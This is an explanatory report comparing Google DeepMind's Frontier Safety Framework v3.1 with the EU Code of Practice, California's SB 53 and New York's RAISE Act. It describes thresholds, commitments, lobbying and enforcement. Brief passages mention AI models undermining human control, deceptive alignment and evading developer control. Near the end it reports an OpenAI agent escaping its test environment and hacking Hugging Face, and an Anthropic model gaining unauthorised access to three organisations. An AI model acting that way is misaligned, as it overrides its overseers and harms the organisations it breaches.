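# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework under the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

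## Google's safety framework and the laws it now has to meet

The Frontier Safety Framework describes how Google looks for severe dangers in its most capable AI models and what it does when it finds them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory and maker of the Gemini models, published the first version in May 2024, when no law required one. Google chose the dangers, warning levels and precautions itself and could change them at any time. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts Google as the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

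Three laws deal with matters that Google had already decided for itself in its Frontier Safety Framework, such as which harms count and when a model is dangerous enough to need special care. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

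### How version 3.1 works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is 20 pages long and covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse by people: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, which means using a very persuasive model to do large-scale damage. The fourth concerns the models themselves. It covers machine learning R&D, in which AI speeds up or takes over the work of building better AI, and misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Google treats both as ways society could lose some of its ability to manage AI risks.

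The framework's main unit is the critical capability level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities it would need to make that harm possible. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level (TCL), for potential harm that is significant but not severe. Only two of the domains have a TCL so far.

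| Risk domain | Critical capability levels | Tracked capability level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Similar help, with a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyber | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None | 2+ |
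| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematic, substantial change of beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | None | 2+ |
| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Stealth and situational awareness: Google cannot rule out that the model significantly undermines human control | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |

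For the misuse levels, Google counts the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, even if existing chatbots already make that harm possible.

TCLs and alert thresholds both sit below a CCL, but a TCL marks a less severe harm, while an alert threshold marks when a model is close to the CCL itself. Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could reach a CCL between assessments. Google therefore sets the alert threshold slightly below the CCL to get warning in time.

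Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff carry out a critical capability assessment. Its core is a set of "early warning evaluations", which are tests that Google builds around specific threat scenarios. In these tests, Google tries to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a real user might supply. A later version of the same model gets another full assessment only if it shows meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for regarding the model's risk as acceptable.

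When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of added safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

The safeguards come in two types. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a stolen copy. Google grades these mitigations on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and has added its own grade, "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with further measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Deployment mitigations govern how people use the model. They include training the model to behave safely, monitoring, acting against accounts, verifying users and patching jailbreaks, which are tricks for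 getting round a model's restrictions. In the machine learning R&D and misalignment domain, Google extends these measures to high-risk uses inside the company, such as letting a model automate AI research.

Google then decides whether the risk is acceptable. A model that has reached no CCL or TCL passes by default. If a model has reached one, the "appropriate governance function" at Google must find the risk left after safeguards acceptable before an external release. At a CCL, the reviewers also need a safety case, which is a written argument, open to assessment, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Security must either reach the recommended grade or satisfy Google on other grounds, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models.

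Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Frontier Risk welcomes the TCLs and the higher security grade, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. The governance section is indeed thin, with only one paragraph that names no committee, office or person.

On its website, Google DeepMind lists four versions, seven to nine months apart:

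- **Version 1.0, 17 May 2024.** Google introduced CCLs in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.
- **Version 2.0, 4 February 2025.** Alongside misuse, Google took up deceptive alignment, the danger of a model that hides its real aims, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records.
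- **Version 3.0, 22 September 2025.** Google added the CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced machine learning R&D abilities, as explained by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.
- **Version 3.1, 17 April 2026.** Google added TCLs, security level 2+, a governance section and a glossary, and merged misalignment with machine learning R&D.

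Version 3.1 was still the latest on that page in late July 2026. Frontier Risk notes that it is the only version without a press release; Google instead added a short passage to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues.

### The three regimes

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most powerful models, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers a year later. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information,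 some of them about model safety and security. It has not named the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google received one.

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the RAISE Act's breadth and lack of specificity but signed it in December 2025, having already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which describes them as aligning the act with California's law.

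| | EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal nature | Binding EU regulation; the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with it | State statute | State statute |
| Who falls under it | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
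| Regulator | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives reports; Attorney General sues | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues |
| Date of effect | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The row on legal nature needs some unpacking, because the same sentence in Google's framework can carry three quite different weights.

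Google promises to release a model that has reached a CCL only after an internal body has accepted the residual risk based on a safety case. In 2024 the framework was purely voluntary, and breaking such a promise would have caused the company some embarrassment. General law against deceiving the public might have applied in a bad enough case, but no AI regulator could have acted on the breach itself, and Google could have removed the promise at any time.

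The Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary in another sense, because a company may decline to sign it but must comply with the AI Act either way. Signing gives the company a recognised way to prove that it meets the Act. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Google has signed the Code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic, counts it among the companies on the Commission's list and stresses that the Code neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it. If Google broke its promise about safety cases, the AI Office would ask whether Google had still assessed and reduced systemic risk as the Act demands. The broken promise would be evidence on that question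 and would weaken Google's claim to have followed the Code.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds and cybersecurity, but the statute leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company. A company that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. If Google uses the Frontier Safety Framework to meet this duty, California would need to prove only that Google had promised a safety case and had not produced it, not that the omission made anyone less safe. New York copied this mechanism in its RAISE Act.

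The California and New York legislatures explicitly built on what companies already did. In their findings, they credit the major developers with voluntarily making safety frameworks an industry best practice, but say that not every developer reports consistently or fully enough. The statutes made these frameworks compulsory but left most of their content to the developers.

### Who falls under the rules

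All three regimes count the floating-point operations used to train a model, but they use the count for different purposes. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and training a large model takes an enormous number of them.

In the EU, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which providers and regulators are to judge with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold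 whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. The EU's 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, did not change Article 51 in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models on the market before 2 August 2025, including any Gemini models of that age, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue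 of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, but all frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents.

New York's original RAISE Act combined the figure of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), dropped the cost test and adopted California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It limits the act to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which excludes almost no product that is sold everywhere.

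The state threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU presumption and outside both state laws. The Commission can also bring in a particular model below its threshold, a power neither state has. Google's own test differs from all three and has no numerical threshold. The glossary of version 3.1 defines a frontier model as one with high-impact capabilities whose general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models. A large model that Google has since surpassed could therefore drop out of the framework's core process while still being covered by the laws. A very capable model trained with little compute could fall under the core process but outside the laws. Google reserves the option to check non-frontier models to see whether they need a full assessment.

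### What is known about Gemini

Google's revenue is many times the threshold. It is harder to tell whether its models meet the computation threshold, because version 3.1 of the framework doesn't say how much computation was used to train any model, and outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

Some of these signs are weaker than they look. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers*, a law firm's guide, places Gemini 3 Pro among the models above 10²³ operations, the Commission's rule of thumb for what counts as a general-purpose model. The threshold for presuming systemic risk is a hundred times higher, and the line in California and New York is a thousand times higher. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, a July 2025 news report, lists Google among the companies whose models the EU rules would cover, but does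 not separate systemic-risk models from the rest.

Google's conduct is better evidence. It signed a Code whose most far-reaching chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. It calls its most powerful models "frontier models", puts them through the framework's evaluations and publishes safety reports on them, including Gemini 3 Pro. Google would have had little reason to prepare for that chapter if it believed all its models fell below 10²⁵ operations. It is therefore fair to assume that the leading Gemini models qualify under the EU rules. They plausibly also exceed the American threshold, which is ten times higher, but this is an inference, and these documents don't show which Gemini models are above 10²⁶ operations.

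Under SB 53, a single model over the compute threshold is enough to make Google a large frontier developer, which must publish and follow a framework. Uncertainty about whether a particular model crosses the threshold mostly affects the reports Google must publish when it releases that model.

California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify that a model or company falls under them. New York may resolve part of the problem sooner. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, and the new office must publish a list of those that have filed. If Google is on the list, outsiders will no longer have to infer whether the company is a large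 frontier developer, but the list need not identify any model.

### Which laws version 3.1 names

When Google published version 3.1, the EU duties had applied for eight months, SB 53 had been in force for more than three months, and the New York amendments were three weeks old. The framework does not present itself as implementing any of them. Its 20 pages do not mention the AI Act, the Code of Practice, the RAISE Act, California or New York. "SB53" appears once, in the first footnote, in the web address of a page about the compliance framework of Anthropic, a competitor. The link is one of six, alongside a British government paper and OpenAI's equivalent policy, cited as background to the remark that "the broader conversation" on such frameworks has informed Google's.

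Google alludes to legal duties only in passing. It says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate" and that its internal governance includes "legal, compliance, and safety reviews".

Google's framework still shares some vocabulary with these laws. The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was already using the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities", apart from a difference in hyphenation, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. The glossary added in version 3.1 describes frontier models as capable of "a wide range of distinctive tasks", a phrase that also appears in SB 53's definition of a foundation model. Company policies and statutes readily borrow stock phrases from each other, so the overlap is weak evidence of anything beyond a shared vocabulary.

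SB 53 still applies to Google's framework even though the framework does not mention it. The law requires a large developer to have, publish and follow a framework, but does not require it to cite the statute. Google does not indicate which passages address which duties, so a reader who wants to check has to match the framework against the statute's ten topics by hand.

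## What Google took on by signing the EU Code of Practice

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice, three days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. By signing, Google made promises far more detailed than the two articles of the Act they support, though its signature created no new law. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55 covers those with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without making clear what that means in practice.

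### The legal effect of a signature

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. But the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so in principle Google could keep every promise in the Code and still break the Act.

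According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that hasn't signed the Code must report its compliance measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. The Commission says that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the Code.

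The gap analysis matters because it keeps the Code relevant to companies that refuse to sign. They aren't bound by the Code's commitments, but the Commission still expects them to explain how they comply with the AI Act, and suggests they compare their own measures with the Code's.

A signatory may withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. The AI Office also said it would presume good faith if a company had not implemented everything at the start, and would not necessarily treat the company as having broken its commitments.

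### Twelve commitments in three chapters

The Code contains twelve commitments, as Digital Policy Alert notes, ten of them in the safety and security chapter. The transparency chapter's one commitment is to document each model and share the relevant information with companies that build on it and, on request, with the AI Office. The copyright chapter's one commitment is to write and follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect rights holders' objections to the use of their work.

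Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory promises to:

1. Adopt a state-of-the-art safety and security framework, follow it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model and develop scenarios for them.
3. Analyse each of those risks by testing the model, estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release.
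4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed with a model only if it meets them.
5. Apply suitable safety measures throughout the model's life.
6. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards, and keep it current.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with the resources to match.
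9. Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay.
10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries of the framework and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Much of this was familiar to Google, which had been publishing its own framework for over a year. The larger change was that the Code gave outsiders a defined role. Google must now give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, it must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

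The Code also requires a framework that is "at least state-of-the-art" (Samwald et al.), so Google has to keep up as other developers find better methods, even if nobody amends the Code. It is hard to say in advance how much work that will involve.

### Google's objections to the drafts

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies it was meant for, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Google was one of its more outspoken critics. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told Politico that the plan was a "step in the wrong direction" just as Europe was trying to restore its competitiveness. Haeck (2025), who reported the remark, described the Code as "in peril" after criticism from Google and Meta.

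According to DIGIT, Walker mainly objected to the provisions on copyright and on third-party testing of models, which he considered redundant or too demanding. He also hinted that Google's signature could depend on discussions in Paris, where governments and companies were about to meet for an AI summit. Joel Kaplan, his counterpart at Meta, used stronger language, complaining of "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements" (quoted in Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*).

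The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, drew objections from two industry lobby groups, CCIA and DOT Europe, according to a press report carried by Youboox. CCIA said the draft threatened trade secrets and objected to "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe thought the draft somewhat improved, but said the Act did not require the external risk assessments that the draft made mandatory before and after release.

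Two changes made during drafting favored the industry. Early drafts counted infringement of fundamental rights among the core systemic risks. The third draft moved it to a second category, which a company has to deal with only if it finds such a risk in its model, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That left four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These closely resemble the domains in Google's own framework. The final version also has less detail on what a company's risk framework should contain and relies more on general principles, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss.

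Google got much less on outside testing. The final Code still treats independent evaluation as the default. A company that uses no external evaluator has to justify this in its Model Report by showing that one of two exceptions applies.

The texts do not show how far Google's lobbying produced the changes. Other companies and trade groups wanted similar things, and the drafters gave their own reason for moving fundamental rights. They argued that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot see, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. The drafters also faced pressure from the other side. Fortune (2025) reported that a coalition of publishers, journalists and film and music companies said the third draft would not make AI companies respect copyright law, days after some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act also criticised the draft.

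### The decision of 30 July 2025

Walker announced Google's decision in a short blog post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. He wrote that the final version of the Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first, but that the Act and the Code together still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. He did not name third-party testing among these concerns, though it had been one of his main targets in February.

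Despite these reservations, Google signed the whole Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). It could have signed only part of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI as calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", a complaint similar to Google's.

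Meta did not sign any part of the Code, and on the day of Google's announcement Kroet (2025) described it as the only American tech giant to have refused. TechFinitive's *Google signs EU AI code despite concerns* quotes Kaplan's explanation that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The article also reports that Google had joined Meta in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, but this claim is second-hand, and Walker's post contains no such request.

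Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 companies among the first signatories. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 full signatories. By September its page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21, as eight little-known signatories were no longer listed and one had been added. Google appears on both Commission lists, and Meta appears on neither.

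### How well Google's reservations hold up

Google's copyright complaint has some independent support. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright in *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), although it thought some of the obligations made sense. Rights holders believed the same draft was too weak. In the final text, the drafters state that the copyright measures do not affect compliance with EU copyright law, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows. The Code therefore does not formally change the law, but a company that signs it might still promise more than the law requires. Walker does not specify in his post which provisions he had in mind.

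The complaint about slower approvals is weaker, at least for the safety chapter, because none of its ten commitments requires the AI Office to approve a model before release. Google decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable and must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

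The Code can still delay a release, because the full risk assessment has to come first. A significant change to a model may also require a new assessment before the change reaches users. Finding outside evaluators and letting them work takes time too. If Walker meant these delays when he spoke of approvals, he was describing the time that testing takes.

His worry about trade secrets is better founded. The AI Office receives the reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and they include information useful to competitors, such as the techniques a company plans to use over the next six months. But the Act's confidentiality rules cover what a company sends in, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries it publishes. The main risk is therefore a leak or break-in at the AI Office, which a company outside the Code would also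 face whenever it had to hand over documents.

### Whether signing was a good bargain

Kaplan's argument against signing is partly right. A signatory accepts specific duties that the Act does not spell out, such as fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and an annual check on whether it has followed its own framework. These duties give the AI Office definite standards by which to judge the company. A company that does not sign can design its own measures and defend them as sufficient.

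It isn't clear how much that freedom is worth. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), which defends the Code, stresses that companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act. They also have to persuade the same regulator that they comply, working from the Act's vaguer text. Signing probably meant less extra work for Google, which already had a framework and a testing programme, than for a company starting from nothing.

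Signing also gives Google some influence. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently, and Walker promised in his post that Google would be "an active voice" for a pro-innovation approach. In *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Whitwam (2025) called the signing a rare move, given that Google had at first opposed the Code as too harsh. There is no public evidence yet that Google has changed how the AI Office interprets any commitment.

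The main benefit offered to signatories was more predictable and less burdensome supervision, and the early evidence that they receive it is mixed. When the Commission began sending formal questions in August 2026, it left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv. This suggests that cooperation helps, though a company could presumably cooperate without signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and still received requests. The AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Signing evidently does not protect a company after a serious incident. Whether it reduces routine scrutiny is still unknown,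 because nobody outside the Commission can compare what Google and Meta have been asked.

On balance, signing seems to have been a sensible choice for Google, even if the promised lighter treatment turns out to be modest. Google would have avoided some deadlines and outside access by not signing, but the AI Office could still have referred to the Code when judging Google's alternative way of complying.

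### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has done

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSET cites Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, as an example of a model with systemic risk. A model of that age has until August 2027 to comply if Google still offers it, while any Gemini model placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025 gets no extra time.

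The AI Office used the new powers within weeks. It probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. Mätzler describes supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

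One set of requests concerned model security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the second set alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), a French news report, gives that figure for both sets together. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.

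Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that an answer was optional. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about AI systems, meaning products built on models. But it describes Article 91 of the Act, which covers model providers, as a power to require documents and information, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

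The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Sending one does not mean that the Commission suspects a breach. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48, and had announced no breach or penalty.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. The requests concerned incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. No public account names Google as a recipient or as the subject of an investigation. Google may have received questions about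 security, or it may be one of the developers that the Commission left out because it was already talking to them.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), an October report, describes draft rules of procedure under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The rules would apply to Google as to other model providers and are not a case against it.

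Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which both happened during testing. Google's signature could matter here, because in the Code Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to manage risk along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. Google has accepted that principle, whether or not the Act covers such incidents. It would therefore be harder for Google than for Meta, which did not sign, to argue that an accident in its own test environment was outside the AI Office's remit.

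The AI Office has limited capacity to pursue such questions. It had 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It has since added a lead scientific adviser for model testing, along with channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

Google has kept arguing for a larger industry role. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for companies to develop safety standards alongside government oversight. They argued that this could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". The Code already gives industry some of this role. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so the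 standards that Google and its competitors agree on would help determine what the AI Office can expect of them.

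## Severe harm, systemic risk and catastrophic risk compared

Google, the EU and the two American states all want developers to guard against very serious harm, but they differ on what counts. Google refers to "severe" harm without defining the word. The EU's "systemic risk" extends to fundamental rights and has no minimum size. California and New York use "catastrophic risk", which they define with a casualty threshold, a damage threshold and a short list of causes.

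### "Severe" and "significant" in Google's framework

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind ties its CCLs to severe harm and its TCLs to harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary explains more than twenty terms, but not "severe" or "significant". Google gives no number of deaths or sum of money for either, so a reader can't tell whether an attack that kills 30 people would count as severe or significant harm.

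The passages on individual domains offer a few hints. Google describes harmful manipulation as misuse that could "reasonably result in large scale harm", so deceiving a few users would presumably not be enough. The harm in machine learning R&D is less direct, since Google treats a weaker ability to manage AI risks as making other dangers more likely. It also says that unrestricted access to a model able to automate AI research "could be catastrophic" without an effective defence, but nothing suggests that it had the American statutory definition in mind.

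### Systemic risk in the EU

An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists three essential features of systemic risk, taken from the AI Act. The risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", it must have a "significant impact on the Union market", and the impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on a model. "Significant" here is unrelated to Google's use of the word for its lower grade of harm. A risk with a significant impact on the EU market could be far worse than anything Google would call significant.

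None of these features is defined by a number. In a statement that accompanies the chapter, the chairs of the drafting group call the first feature the core of the definition. It requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When drafting the chapter, the chairs assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and they named Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model it concerns. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy on METR's website, paraphrases systemic risks as those that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm". This adds foreseeability, which the American laws also include.

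The Code describes the four specified risks, which every signatory must examine, as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control:** people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.
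- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are whole populations or a few people with high-stakes decisions to make.

A signatory must also list other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole that could be systemic. It must draw on a very broad set of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The examples also include illegal or hateful content, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

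The company doesn't have to treat every risk on the list as systemic. It asks, among other things, whether a risk grows with the model's abilities or its number of users, how fast the harm could arrive, whether it could set off other harms, and whether anyone could undo it. Then it decides which of the listed risks its model poses.

Google's framework has no comparable list. Google writes that it considers "a wide range of risks" in its research, that it may add domains later, and that it addresses risks outside the framework through its other responsibility practices. But version 3.1 sets capability levels only for its four domains. That is compatible with the Code if Google went through the longer list and found no systemic risks on it. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Google describes its search for risks only in general terms and names none of the risks it considered and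 rejected.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of a certain size. Either more than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured, or there must be more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

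1. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large number of deaths is therefore not enough to meet the definition. If a model helped terrorists plan a bombing with ordinary explosives and hundreds of people died, the risk would still fall outside the definition, because the model would have done none of the listed things.

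California also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lost property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, records that amendments addressing opponents' concerns added several of these exclusions and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk.

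Under both the exclusion for public information and Google's baseline for misuse, a developer cannot dismiss a danger just because another company's chatbot already gives the same answers. Google can, however, consider competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

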